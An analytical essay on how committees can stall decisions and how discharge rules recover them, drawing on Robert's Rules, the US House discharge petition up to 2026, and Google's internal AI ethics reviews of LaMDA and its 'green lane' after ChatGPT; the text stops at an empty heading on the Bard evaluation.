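# Could AI companies' safety committees be used to stall decisions, and could a discharge rule force them out?

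## How an assembly refers, buries and recovers a question

Parliamentary procedure is the set of rules a group of equals uses to make decisions in a meeting. The rules cover who may speak, in what order, and how many votes a proposal needs. Clubs, churches, unions, town councils and legislatures all use some version of them. An assembly often sends a proposal to a committee of a few people for study before it votes, and a member who dislikes the proposal can support the study in the hope that the vote never comes.

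Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, also have committees. These committees review the dangers of a new model or product, often before the company releases it. Like a club's committee, they can be slow for good or bad reasons. Assemblies have had much longer than AI companies to work out, through parliamentary law, how to tell the difference.

The usual rulebook in the United States is *Robert's Rules of Order*, which Henry M. Robert first published in 1876. The current text is the twelfth edition (Robert's Rules Association, 2020). MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington State, considers it the same in substance as the eleventh. *What's New in the 12th Edition of Robert's Rules of Order* (Robert's Rules Association, 2020) has 89 entries, and none of them changes the votes needed to take a question back from a committee.

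### What happens to a motion that goes to committee

A motion is pending once a member has proposed it, another member has seconded it, and the chair has put it before the meeting. Any member who gets the floor may then move to refer it (the older word is "commit"). *Robert's Rules of Order Newly Revised* (Robert et al., 2011, 11th ed.) says the purpose is to have a small group investigate the question and put it into better condition for the assembly. The motion to refer needs a second and a majority vote. Members may debate whether to refer and on what terms, but not the merits of the proposal itself.

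The motion should name the committee. If the committee does not exist yet, the motion should also specify its size and how the assembly will choose its members. If the mover omits these details, the chair asks for them, and the assembly has to settle them before it takes up ordinary new business.

The assembly can also attach binding instructions on when the committee meets, whether it hires an expert, how much money it may spend and when it must report. It can also give the committee "full power" to act in a particular case. But instructions are optional, so a committee may have no deadline for its report. Civility, a firm that teaches meeting rules, sensibly always includes a deadline in its model wording ("no later than the next quarterly meeting").

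The committee may recommend any amendment, including one the assembly has already rejected. Until the committee reports, its parent body (the body that sent it the question) can give it further instructions by majority vote. When the report comes, the motion stands before the assembly as if somebody had just introduced it.

While a committee holds a question, the assembly cannot consider another motion on practically the same question, so a frustrated member cannot reword the proposal and try again next month. The *Outline of Robert's Rules of Order*, a handout from North Dakota State University, explains that if nobody set a date, the motion does not return until the committee is ready or the members fix a time. Burying a question means leaving it in that state, with no report and no decision, until it lapses.

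### Other ways to put a question off

Robert's Rules has three other motions that people confuse with referral. All four ordinarily pass by a simple majority, but they differ in what members may debate and how the question comes back.

| Motion | What members may debate | What happens to the question | How it comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a committee | Only whether and how to refer | A committee studies it | The committee reports, or the assembly takes it away from the committee |
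| Postpone to a certain time | Only the postponement | It waits for a named day, meeting or event | By itself, when the time arrives |
| Lay on the table | Nothing | It lies aside while the assembly deals with something urgent | A majority votes to take it up again; if nobody moves this by the end of the next regular session at the latest, it dies |
| Postpone indefinitely | The merits of the proposal | It is dead for the session | Somebody proposes it afresh at a later session |

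Americans often say "table it" when they mean "kill it". The Churchwide Assembly's *Synopsis of Robert's Rules of Order Newly Revised* (2022), a guide for delegates to a Lutheran church's national meeting, warns against this misuse. Members who want to kill a motion without voting on it directly should move to postpone it indefinitely. This is at least candid, because opponents have to argue against the proposal in the open and a majority has to drop it.

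A member who hopes never to see a proposal again can vote to refer it to a committee. In debate, he only has to say that it needs more work, which may well be true.

### Why referral is legitimate even when it delays

Referral has a legitimate purpose. Henry Robert wrote in the 1915 edition, in the chapter *Art. IX. Committees and Boards*, that assemblies usually have committees do all the preliminary work on matters that come before them. Two hundred people cannot draft a budget from the floor, for example. Study takes time, so any honest referral delays the decision, and the majority that votes for it has accepted the delay.

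Referral is limited by the rule against dilatory motions, meaning motions that obstruct what the assembly plainly wants to do. Robert and colleagues say the chair should refuse any motion to refer that is obviously absurd or unreasonable, for instance because the time involved would defeat the purpose of the proposal. Suppose a society is debating whether to send a delegation to a hearing on 10 May, and a member moves to refer the matter to a committee that will report in June. The chair should rule that motion out of order. If the member had asked for a report by 3 May, the motion would be in order, even if everybody in the room knew that the member opposed the delegation.

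So the chair judges a referral by what it would do and gives little weight to motive. If the same few members obstruct repeatedly, the chair may stop recognising them, but a chair who merely suspects bad faith has to give the member the benefit of the doubt. I find it hard to see how the rule could be otherwise, since an honest referral and a dishonest one look the same from the outside.

American intelligence officers took advantage of this in the Second World War. On 17 January 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency, issued the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*, with suggestions for people who wanted to damage an enemy organisation from the inside. For meetings, it advised, "When possible, refer all matters to committees, for 'further study and consideration.'" The committees should be as large as possible, and never smaller than five. The manual also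 suggested haggling over the precise wording of minutes and urging colleagues to be "reasonable" and avoid haste. It is evidence that professionals thought referral would work as sabotage, but conscientious committee members also do most of these things routinely, so the manual can't be used to show that any particular referral is sabotage.

### Taking the question back

The remedy is a motion to discharge the committee, which takes a matter away from it before its final report so that the parent body can decide. Any member may make the motion when no other question is pending, and it needs a second. Unlike debate on referral, debate on discharge can go into the merits of the buried question, so a member who makes the motion can get those merits debated even if it fails.

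Discharge reverses something that the assembly has already decided, and for that reason it is normally harder to pass than the referral was. In section 36 of the current edition, Robert's Rules Association gives three ways to reach the required vote, any one of which is enough:

- two thirds of the votes cast, if nobody gave notice beforehand;
- a simple majority of the votes cast, if a member gave notice at the previous meeting (no more than about a quarter of a year earlier) or in the call of the present one;
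- a majority of the entire membership, present or not.

A simple majority is enough, without notice, if the committee has missed its deadline to report or while the assembly is considering a partial report from it. The book justifies these two exceptions as a way to stop committees from delaying business.

Take a society with 100 members, of whom 60 turn up and vote. It took 31 votes to send the question to committee. Without notice it takes 40 to get it back, so 21 members who like the delay can keep it going until the next meeting. With notice, 31 are enough. If the committee has missed its date, 31 are enough on the spot. (The majority of the whole membership, 51, only becomes the easier route when attendance is above about 76.)

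A simple majority can also recover a question more slowly, without giving notice at any stage. If the original referral set no date for a report, the majority can instruct the committee to report by a reasonable date, and can discharge the committee if it misses that date. A persistent majority in an ordinary assembly can therefore always recover its question, and a committee can bury it only for as long as the majority consents or fails to notice. This seems to me the best defence of referral, but it depends entirely on the members having somewhere to make the motion.

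When the assembly discharges a committee, a motion that was pending when the assembly referred it comes back automatically. If the assembly referred a subject when no motion was pending, a member has to make a new motion before the assembly can consider it. Members can therefore win the discharge vote and still lose the question by forgetting to make that motion.

GPO's *Discharge of Committees* (1992), a chapter from a manual of US Senate procedure, records that in 1932 some 24 senators petitioned the Judiciary Committee to report resolutions on the repeal of Prohibition so that the Senate could vote on them. The petition had no parliamentary status, whereas a motion to discharge would have had it.

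Assemblies can write their own versions of the rule. The US House of Representatives uses a petition that needs 218 signatures. Stanford's student senate has a three-sentence rule, *Motion to Discharge from Committee* (1994). It gives supporters of discharge three minutes in total and opponents another three, and the committee's chair has first claim on the opponents' time. Speakers may discuss only whether the senate needs to act immediately and whether the item needs committee review first.

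Stanford's restriction on subject is the opposite of the approach in Robert's Rules, under which a vote on discharge easily turns into a rehearsal of the vote on the proposal. At Stanford, two senators who disagreed about the proposal could still agree that the committee had had long enough. The committee's chair was also guaranteed a chance to explain the delay, which is fair to a committee that has been working hard on a difficult question, though three minutes is probably too short for anything technical.

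### Who gains while the question waits

Whether a delay does any harm depends on the default while pending, meaning what happens until the decision is made. In a club the default is rarely in doubt. For example, the club does not buy a building until its members vote to. In a company, the plan in question can either go ahead or wait in the meantime, and somebody has usually chosen which.

Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and its policy is not to release any model until the safety committee has reported. A slow committee delays the release, which helps people who think the model is dangerous and hurts the sales team. Now suppose the company already sells a chatbot, an engineer proposes an age check for it, and an executive refers the proposal to the same committee. The chatbot stays on sale without the age check until the committee reports, so delay helps anyone who opposes the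 check, perhaps because it would drive away users, and hurts the people worried about safety.

The committee may behave identically in both cases, but the default differs, and delay helps whoever prefers the default. If a change would pass today, a referral guarantees its opponents weeks of delay and some chance that the question never comes back, without their having to win an argument. The exception is when a proposal would fail today. Its supporters may then want a referral themselves, because it keeps the proposal under consideration until they have better evidence or more votes.

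So whether discharge improves safety depends on what the committee is holding up. In the release case, letting the executives discharge the committee would remove a check on a dangerous product, while in the age-check case it would let a stalled protection go ahead. A company can also bypass a committee without any delay, by deciding or acting without sending it a matter it should review. Shipping the model while the review is still open comes close to this, whatever the committee later reports.

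### Telling study from burial

A motion to refer looks the same whether it is meant to study a question or bury it, so evidence of its purpose has to come from the terms of the referral and what happened next.

One consideration is whether the committee received a question in writing. When an assembly refers a pending motion, the committee gets the words on which the assembly would otherwise have voted. But an executive who asks some colleagues to "think about the risks" hasn't given them a specific question, so they can't be late in answering it.

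A missing report date is weak evidence of stalling, because people forget to set one and some research questions have no predictable end. A date that passes without a report or an extension is much stronger evidence, and Robert's Rules treats it that way by lowering the vote needed to discharge the committee.

The committee also needs the means to answer the question. An assembly can authorise a committee to hire an expert and spend money. Three volunteers asked to find out whether a roof is sound are unlikely to produce a useful report if the assembly refuses to pay for a surveyor. An AI company's committee would need staff time, access to the model and computing power for tests.

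Finally, somebody must have a duty to report to a body that will notice if no report comes. Robert's Rules has a small gap here. At an ordinary meeting, the chair calls only on special committees that are ready to report or were instructed to, so one with no such instructions and nothing to say can go unmentioned for meeting after meeting.

A referral that lacks all four creates an opportunity for delay, but showing that a delay occurred requires a record that a question was referred and no answer came back. A participant's account that colleagues deliberately held up a question is an allegation, though it may be well-founded. Dated documents showing the question, the deadline and the lack of an answer would establish the delay, but usually not the motive.

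These checks carry over to a frontier developer's safety committee, but the remedy mostly does not. Such a committee is a group of executives, staff or directors that reviews a model or product for danger and then approves it, blocks it or advises the person who decides. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had one in some form. Members who are employees are not equals, because some of them report to others, and often to the executive who referred the matter. They can also lose their seats, and possibly their jobs. Whoever appoints a society's committee can normally remove its members too, but a removed member still has a vote in the assembly. A legislature publishes its proceedings and a society keeps minutes for its members, while a company's record of what it referred, and when, is normally private. A company also generally has no meeting where someone without rank can move that the committee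 be discharged. A committee of the board of directors is closer to the parliamentary model, since directors vote as equals and the full board can usually take a matter back, but the employees who know that a question has stalled do not sit on the board.

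## The US House discharge petition

The 435 members of the House of Representatives have equal votes, but most of them cannot get a proposal debated. The majority party's leaders, headed by the Speaker, control what reaches the floor, and a bill normally waits in committee until the committee reports it to the full House. Committees have no general duty to report bills, so a committee can stop almost any bill by doing nothing (Beth, 2015, *The Discharge Rule in the House*).

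The House is somewhere between a club and a company. No one can take away a member's vote for being uncooperative, but a few leaders set the agenda and can punish members who defy them. The discharge petition gives members a way to bypass those leaders, and records of how often it has worked go back to 1931.

### How the rule got its present form

The House adopted its first discharge rule in June 1910, during a revolt against Speaker Joseph Cannon. According to JD Supra's *Discharge Petition*, a law firm's account of the procedure, members of Cannon's own party were tired of him blocking popular bills. According to its annotated rules, the House amended the discharge rule in 1911, 1912, 1924 and 1925, then adopted a new one on 8 December 1931 that is the basis of today's rule.

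The 1931 version required signatures from a third of the House, or 145 members. Six petitions reached that number in 1933–34, and in January 1935 the House raised the requirement to 218, a majority of its whole membership. For the next 90 years, no two-year Congress produced more than four successful petitions.

In 1993 the House began making signers' names public while a petition is still open. In 2019 it stopped limiting discharge motions to the second and fourth Mondays of the month.

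### The steps

The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) describes the current procedure, which counts time in legislative days. One legislative day normally passes each day the House meets, and none pass while it is away.

1. A bill sits in committee for 30 legislative days without a report.
2. Any member files a petition with the Clerk of the House.
3. Members sign it in the chamber while the House is in session. They can withdraw their names until the petition has 218.
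4. At 218 the list freezes, and the motion to discharge waits on a special calendar for at least seven legislative days.
5. A signer announces an intention to call up the motion, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days.
6. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes. If a majority of those voting agree, supporters can move to take up the bill.

The House discharge petition is harder to use than the ordinary motion to discharge in Robert's Rules. Supporters need a majority of the entire membership to get a vote, and then they have to win it. House committees normally have no deadline, so they don't become easier to discharge by missing one.

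A petition aimed directly at a bill is also vulnerable because the committee can wait until all 218 members have signed and then report the bill. This makes the petition moot, since a committee can't be discharged from a bill it no longer holds. The bill may then go nowhere, because the leaders still control the schedule.

Supporters usually avoid this by petitioning for a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms for debating a particular bill. The Rules Committee, which works for the majority's leaders, normally writes these resolutions, but a member can draft one instead. Once the resolution has spent seven legislative days in the Rules Committee and the bill has spent 30 in its own committee, the member can file a petition to take the resolution out of the Rules Committee. That petition can go ahead whether or not the original committee reports the bill.

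Discharge has a drawback even when it works. Beth notes that an unreported bill reaches the floor without committee amendments or a written report to guide members. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, told the Washington Examiner that members should work through the committees because they "do hard work" (*How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*, 2026). That objection is reasonable when the committee is working on the bill, but weaker when the committee doesn't intend to act.

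### What petitions achieved before 2025

Beth had earlier counted every petition from 1931 to 2002 for the Congressional Research Service, in *The Discharge Rule in the House* (2003). Members filed 563 petitions, but only 47 gained enough signatures. The House voted to discharge 26 times and passed 19 of the measures. Two became law: the first federal minimum wage act, in 1938, and a pay act for federal employees in the Congress of 1959–60. Two others changed the House's own rules, which the House can do without the Senate or the president.

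The rate of about one law for every 280 petitions may understate the procedure's usefulness, because it leaves out bills that leaders let through by another route. The House took up ten measures this way after their petitions had enough signatures, and eight received final approval, which for an ordinary bill means becoming law. It also took up 32 measures whose petitions were still open, and 17 of those received final approval. In total, 25 measures succeeded after leaders or committees gave way, or at least appeared to, compared with four through discharge itself.

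The 17 are weaker evidence than the eight. Some of those petitions may have had hardly any signatures, in which case the committee was probably going to act anyway. The Clerk kept the lists of signatures confidential for most of the period, so nobody can check how many most of the petitions had.

The next petition to reach 218 signatures after 2002 was a 2015 petition to renew the Export-Import Bank. It got all its signatures in one day. Two more succeeded in 2024, on tax relief for disaster victims and on Social Security benefits, and both bills became law.

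### Nine petitions in one Congress

Nine petitions reached 218 between the start of the 2025–2027 Congress and November 2026.

| What the petition sought | Reached 218 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy voting for members with new babies | March 2025 | Leaders offered a substitute, and the House set the proposal aside in April |
| Release of the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein | 12 November 2025 | Became law on 19 November 2025 |
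| Bargaining rights for most federal employees | November 2025 | House passed it 231–195 on 11 December 2025 |
| Three more years of enhanced health insurance tax credits | 17 December 2025 | House passed it 230–196 on 8 January 2026 |
| Temporary protected status for Haitians | March 2026 | House passed it 224–204 on 16 April 2026 |
| Aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia | May 2026 | House passed it 226–195 on 4 June 2026 |
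| Deadlines and binding arbitration for first union contracts | 20 May 2026 | House passed it 230–193 on 9 June 2026 |
| Full retirement pay for veterans with combat injuries | 15 September 2026 | House passed it 392–18 on 12 November 2026 |
| A right to sue over withheld Epstein files | 11 November 2026 | House passed it 419–4 on 1 December 2026; Senate passed it the next day and sent it to the President |

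The total may be ten, because Axios counted eight by 20 May in *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026), while the table lists only seven by that date.

By mid-June 2026, six of these bills had passed the House, but only the first Epstein bill had become law. Several of the others were still in the Senate, where leaders could also keep them from a vote and a House petition has no force.

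The usual explanation for the surge is the narrow Republican majority. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that the House had 219 Republicans and 213 Democrats in December 2025, so a united Democratic Party needed only five Republican signatures. Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican behind both Epstein petitions, told NOTUS that the margin mattered more than Speaker Mike Johnson's leadership.

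The thin Republican majority surely explains most of the rise in successful petitions, but it was almost as thin in 2023–24. Wolfensberger, writing in *The Hill*, counted 20 petitions in that Congress, two of which qualified for a vote, compared with four of 13 in 2025 alone. A narrow margin helps only if some majority members badly want a bill that their leaders are holding back. Don Bacon, a retiring Nebraska Republican who signed four of the six petitions whose bills had passed by June, complained to the *Washington Examiner* that Johnson had kept the Ukraine bill off the floor for a year and a half.

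### The first Epstein petition

Epstein was a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Massie and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted to make the Justice Department release its files on him, and Massie opened a petition on 2 September 2025.

Resistance to the petition began the same day. The House Oversight Committee released 33,000 files within hours, which gave Republicans a reason to call the petition unnecessary, the Washington Examiner reported in *House GOP leadership fights back against discharge petitions*. A White House official told the paper that helping Massie would count as "a very hostile act to the administration". Three other Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Nancy Mace and Lauren Boebert, signed anyway. With Massie and every Democrat then in the House, that made 217 signatures.

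Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who had promised to provide the last signature, won a special election on 23 September. Johnson was keeping the House out of session during a government shutdown and did not swear her in until 12 November, seven weeks later. She signed that day. Democrats alleged that Johnson had delayed the oath to keep the files from being released. They noted that in April he had sworn in two Florida Republicans the day after their elections, when the House was also not in regular session. Johnson denied any connection and said he had already arranged the Florida ceremony. The dates show that the delay held up the petition, but they don't show Johnson's reason for it.

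Signers could still withdraw until the list froze. *Notes on Discharge Petitions*, from Outside the Beltway, says Trump took Boebert into the White House Situation Room to try to change her mind. She kept her name on the list.

Once the petition had 218 signatures, Johnson brought the text to the floor as an ordinary bill, under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The House passed it 427–1 on 18 November, and the Senate agreed by unanimous consent. Trump, who had opposed the bill before endorsing it, signed it on 19 November. Gathering the signatures had taken ten weeks, and the remaining steps took one week. The House never voted on the motion to discharge, so in the older statistics this would count as a measure that leaders released after a completed petition.

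### How leaders resist

In the Epstein case, leaders tried to sway the signers, but leaders can also offer an alternative. The seven-day wait after the last signature gives the Rules Committee time to report its own special rule for the same bill, or for a different bill on the same subject. If the House adopts that rule, members get a vote on terms the leaders chose.

The first petition of 2025 ended with a substitute of this kind. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had gathered 218 signatures for a proposal to let new parents vote by proxy, through a colleague. Johnson's side offered vote pairing, in which an absent member must find a member who is present, would have voted the other way, and agrees not to vote. The result is the same as if both had voted. The House accepted the arrangement and disposed of Luna's proposal in a separate resolution.

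A substitute bill can also fail. Democrats opened the veterans' petition in May 2026, and weeks later Republicans produced a rival bill that would have paid for the extra benefits by cutting those for tinnitus and sleep apnoea. *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that some veterans' groups objected and the rival bill stalled. In September, the petition got the last signature it needed.

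The timetable also causes delay. No Labels, in *Why discharge petitions are gaining traction in today's House*, calculates that a Speaker can hold off a vote for nine legislative days after a petition reaches 218 signatures, and a recess makes the wait longer. The petition on health insurance credits qualified on 17 December 2025, just before the House went home for the holidays. Its sponsor, the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, could not give notice until 6 January. The House voted 221–205 to discharge the next day, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. The credits had already expired by default on 31 December, although a majority had signed early enough for a vote before that deadline.

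JD Supra also describes Johnson blocking petitions against Trump's tariffs from April 2025 until February 2026, but this seems to confuse two procedures. The tariffs rested on declarations of national emergency, and the National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution that would end one. The House voted that certain days would not count as calendar days, which delayed that deadline but did not affect the timing of discharge petitions. On 10 February 2026, three Republicans joined every Democrat to vote down a further attempt. Anyone drafting a time limit should therefore specify who can suspend it.

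Finally, leaders can try to change the rule. In Axios' *Congress rebuilds this rare "Hail Mary" tactic into a major new weapon* (2025), Johnson called petitions "too common" and said he would consider making them harder to use, and Scalise wanted a higher threshold. Massie called the petition a "last vestige of democracy".

### When the power to discharge matters

Political scientists have a simple model of this kind of agenda control. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a well-known version in 1978, in which officials make voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay applied the idea to legislative committees in 1983. In the model, every policy is a point on a line, and everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal point.

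Suppose the line runs from 0 to 10, the status quo is at 3, and a bill would move policy to 6. The committee's ideal is 2, and the floor's ideal (strictly, its middle member's) is 6. The status quo is 1 away from the committee's ideal and the bill is 4 away, so the committee does not report the bill. The bill matches the floor's ideal and the status quo is 3 away from it, so the floor would discharge the committee if it could.

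The halfway point between the status quo and the bill is 4.5, and only a body whose ideal lies above that prefers the bill. If the floor's ideal were 4, it would want slightly more than the status quo, but the bill would be 2 away and the status quo only 1, so it would leave the bill in committee. If instead the committee's ideal were 5, it would prefer the bill and report it, and no discharge would be needed. In this model, discharge changes the result only when the parent body wants the bill and the committee doesn't. If the same people choose both the committee and its parent body for their opposition to the bill, even the best discharge rule will go unused.

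The basic model assumes that members lose nothing by asking for a vote, but in the House they do. A member whose ideal is *x*, somewhere between 3 and 6, gains (*x* − 3) − (6 − *x*), or 2*x* − 9, from replacing the status quo with the bill. If signing means a loss of *c* in the same units, the member signs only when *x* is greater than 4.5 + *c*/2. A loss of 1 moves the cut-off from 4.5 to 5, and a loss of 2 moves it to 5.5. At a loss of 3 nobody signs, because no member has more than 3 to gain. A large majority of the House can therefore favour a bill without enough members signing the petition.

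Recent votes look much like this. Seven Republicans signed the petition on union contracts, and 28 voted for the bill. Four signed the first Epstein petition, and almost every Republican voted for the bill. The gap overstates the number of secret supporters, because it is easy to vote for a bill that will pass anyway, and Trump had endorsed the Epstein bill by the time of the vote. But it seems very likely that some members wanted these bills and did not want to be seen asking for them.

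### Secret or public signatures

Until 1993, the Clerk published the signers' names only once a petition had the required 218 signatures. A member could tell voters he supported a bill, decline to sign its petition, and expect nobody to find out. Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, started a petition to change this rule. According to Leader's Edge (2026), an insurance trade magazine, he threatened to publish the names of everyone who had not signed, and *The Wall Street Journal* printed the list. His petition got enough signatures, and the House adopted the change 384–40.

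Anyone can now see who has signed a discharge petition. The Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 25* (2026), for example, lists each signer's party, district and date of signing. Unfortunately, party leaders can also see how many signatures are missing and know who might supply them, so the last few signers face most of the pressure. In 1994, a petition on spending cuts known as the "A to Z" plan stopped at 204 signatures after the leadership campaigned against it. *Cosponsors and Wafflers from A to Z*, political scientist Keith Krehbiel's 1995 article on the episode, is named after members who cosponsored the bill but would not sign the petition.

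What happened to the Republicans who signed the Epstein petition probably did not encourage others to sign. By June 2026 Greene had left Congress amid a feud with Trump, and Massie had lost a primary to a Trump-backed challenger. Mace was leaving after a failed run for governor, which may have had little to do with the petition. Only Boebert was likely to return. Massie's second petition reached 218 signatures that November. *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (ABC News, 2026) described the petition's four Republican signers as lame ducks, who were already leaving the House and so had less to lose by signing.

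Publicity can also help a signer in a competitive seat. Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican in a very competitive seat, signed three of the six petitions whose bills had passed by June, and told the Washington Examiner that he supports legislation that is good for his district. But Virginia Foxx, who chairs the Rules Committee, said, "Nobody should ever sign a discharge petition if you're in the majority." According to exiledpolicy, in *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*, Foxx has also wanted campaign contributions back from Republicans in close races, several of whom had signed petitions.

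Public lists may also encourage posturing. Of the 72 petitions that members filed from 1993 to 2002, 30 got 60 signatures or fewer, including nine that got three or fewer. Some of these were presumably never meant to succeed. But nobody has comparable figures from the secret period, so it is hard to tell whether publicity increased posturing.

A legislature should probably make the signatures on a discharge petition public. Voters need to know what their representatives did, and the nine recent successes show that public signatures don't make discharge impossible. But the old rule released the names together, and only if the petition succeeded, so nobody was exposed for signing one that failed. Employees would benefit much more from that protection, since they don't answer to voters and an employer can dismiss a signer, which a Speaker can't.

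## Google's internal review of its chatbots, 2021–2023

In 2020, two Google researchers wanted the company to release their chatbot, but they could only ask its executives, who kept refusing. A member of Congress who wants to free a stalled bill can at least try to persuade 217 colleagues to sign a discharge petition. Early in 2023, two Google reviewers tried to stop the release of a chatbot and also failed. Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive throughout.

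### The chatbot that stayed inside

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT and similar programs), joined later, and the team renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The fullest account of what followed is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

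The two men asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, tried to get it into the Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration version. Executives turned them down several times, saying at least once that the chatbot fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Those standards came from the AI Principles, which Google had adopted in 2018 after staff protested against its military work. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons".

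In May 2021 Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference with two prerecorded conversations, in which it played Pluto and a paper airplane. The public still could not use it. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left late that year and founded Character, a chatbot company.

Google again considered releasing the chatbot at its May 2022 conference. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the plan when his claims began causing controversy internally. Google later fired him and said his concerns had no merit.

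Executives answered the researchers' question several times, each time with a no, so the delay, though long, doesn't fit the definition of burying a question. Nothing in the reporting shows that a committee held up LaMDA past the date when the committee should have reported.

The executives' motives are harder to establish. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared for Google's reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its parent company's revenue. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that executives themselves raised the concern about reputation at a staff meeting soon after ChatGPT appeared. LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed* reports that Pichai later told the podcast host John Collison that Google had waited because of safety and quality.

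These reasons are compatible, since a chatbot that invents facts is bad for users and for the brand. But executives can also use a safety review as a respectable reason to refuse a product they dislike for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted without published minutes.

### What the committees did in 2020 and 2021

Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM in 2021 and described several decisions that the companies had not made public. Microsoft set up its ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. The table lists the cases from Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), which carried the Reuters report.

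| Committee | Members | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's "Lemonaid" | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | A financial firm's request, in September 2020, for AI to help decide who gets a loan | Unanimous refusal in October 2020, and a halt to all deals on creditworthiness |
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen top executives and engineers | New services that infer people's emotions | Held back in 2020 |
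| Google Cloud's "Iced Tea" | Not reported | A service, released in 2015, that sorts photos of people by four facial expressions | Placed under review in 2021 |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering | Software that copies a voice from a short sample | More than two years of debate, then full release in February 2021 with restrictions |
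| IBM's AI Ethics Board | About 20 department leaders | A client's request, early in the pandemic, for face recognition that spots fevers and face coverings | Refused |

Microsoft's panel took the longest, at two years, but there is good reason to think it was studying the question rather than stalling. The software could restore speech to people who had lost it, but it could also fake a politician's voice. The panel eventually decided that Microsoft must verify that the person whose voice is copied has consented, and that trained staff must approve each purchase. A committee that wanted to block the product would probably not have written conditions for selling it.

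Lemonaid reached its refusal much more quickly, within weeks. The committee worried that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination. Its wider ban on credit deals was more open-ended, because it was to last until research on unfair bias caught up. The committee told the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to build such products "someday". Reuters mentioned no date for reviewing the ban and no test for when the research would be good enough.

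In most of these cases, the company did not sell the product while the review was pending, so delay hurt the sales team and protected the public. The exception was the photo service, which had been available for six years when Iced Tea began reviewing it. If it stayed available during the review, a slow committee would have helped the people who wanted to keep selling it.

The examples probably make the committees look more influential than they were, because Reuters got them from the people who ran the committees, who had little reason to volunteer a case in which executives overruled them. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly independent and transparent ethics committees would be better than any other solution, but he didn't think they were realistic.

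Two employees also told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of Google's products and features were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google Cloud's process and a mandatory check for sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Research papers did have to go through review, according to Bloomberg's report, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). A product team could therefore often skip ethics review without breaking the rules, while a researcher needed a review to publish a warning about the same technology.

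In 2020 Google blocked a paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. Gebru said Google then fired her. Google denied this and said the research was not rigorous enough. In January 2022 Google's reviewers asked El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, for substantial changes to a paper on the security and privacy weaknesses of large models. He refused and published it through his university instead.

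### Code red and the green lane

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Pichai declared a "code red", and within two weeks the Advanced Technology Review Council met to discuss Google's plans. Its members included Jeff Dean, who ran research and AI, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer. They reviewed products including an image generator and a third version of an app for testing prototypes, according to a January 2023 New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald.

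One account of Walker's message to the council comes from Jen Gennai, who founded and led the Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against the AI Principles. She attended the meeting and described it to her staff, and The New York Times heard a recording of her description. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the Times article, quotes her version of Walker's words: "This is the company priority." He asked for the executives' concerns and then told them, "Let's get in line." Walker asked them to fast-track AI projects and said that Pichai was pushing hard for release. Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

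Gennai also met her own team that December. Google scored products on several measures of readiness for release, and she said some scores could now be lower. Child safety still had to reach 100 percent. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, where the team might otherwise have insisted on 99.

In January 2023, The New York Times described a Google slide presentation that included a "green lane" for review, a fast track meant to get the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. The slides also proposed that teams building AI find ways to conduct their own reviews, and that Google "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

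These three changes would have different effects. A faster review resembles an assembly's instruction to a committee to report by a certain date, which can be reasonable. But the newspaper described the aim as quicker approval, and a deadline to approve a product leaves reviewers less freedom than a deadline to reach a decision. Self-review moves the decision from the reviewers to the product's sponsors. Recalibration keeps the reviewers but changes their standard, so a product that failed in November could pass in January without any improvement.

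Google did not publish the green lane's terms, so outsiders don't know how many days it saved or whether a reviewer could send a difficult product back to the ordinary track. The slides listed accuracy, safety and removing misinformation as the priorities for a planned search chatbot. They set a lower standard for other products, for which Google would try to curb toxic or dangerous output rather than prevent it. In *Responsible AI*, its own account of 2022, Google described its governance under the AI Principles as "more formalized" and listed ethics reviews and executive accountability among its parts.

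### The dispute over the Bard evaluation

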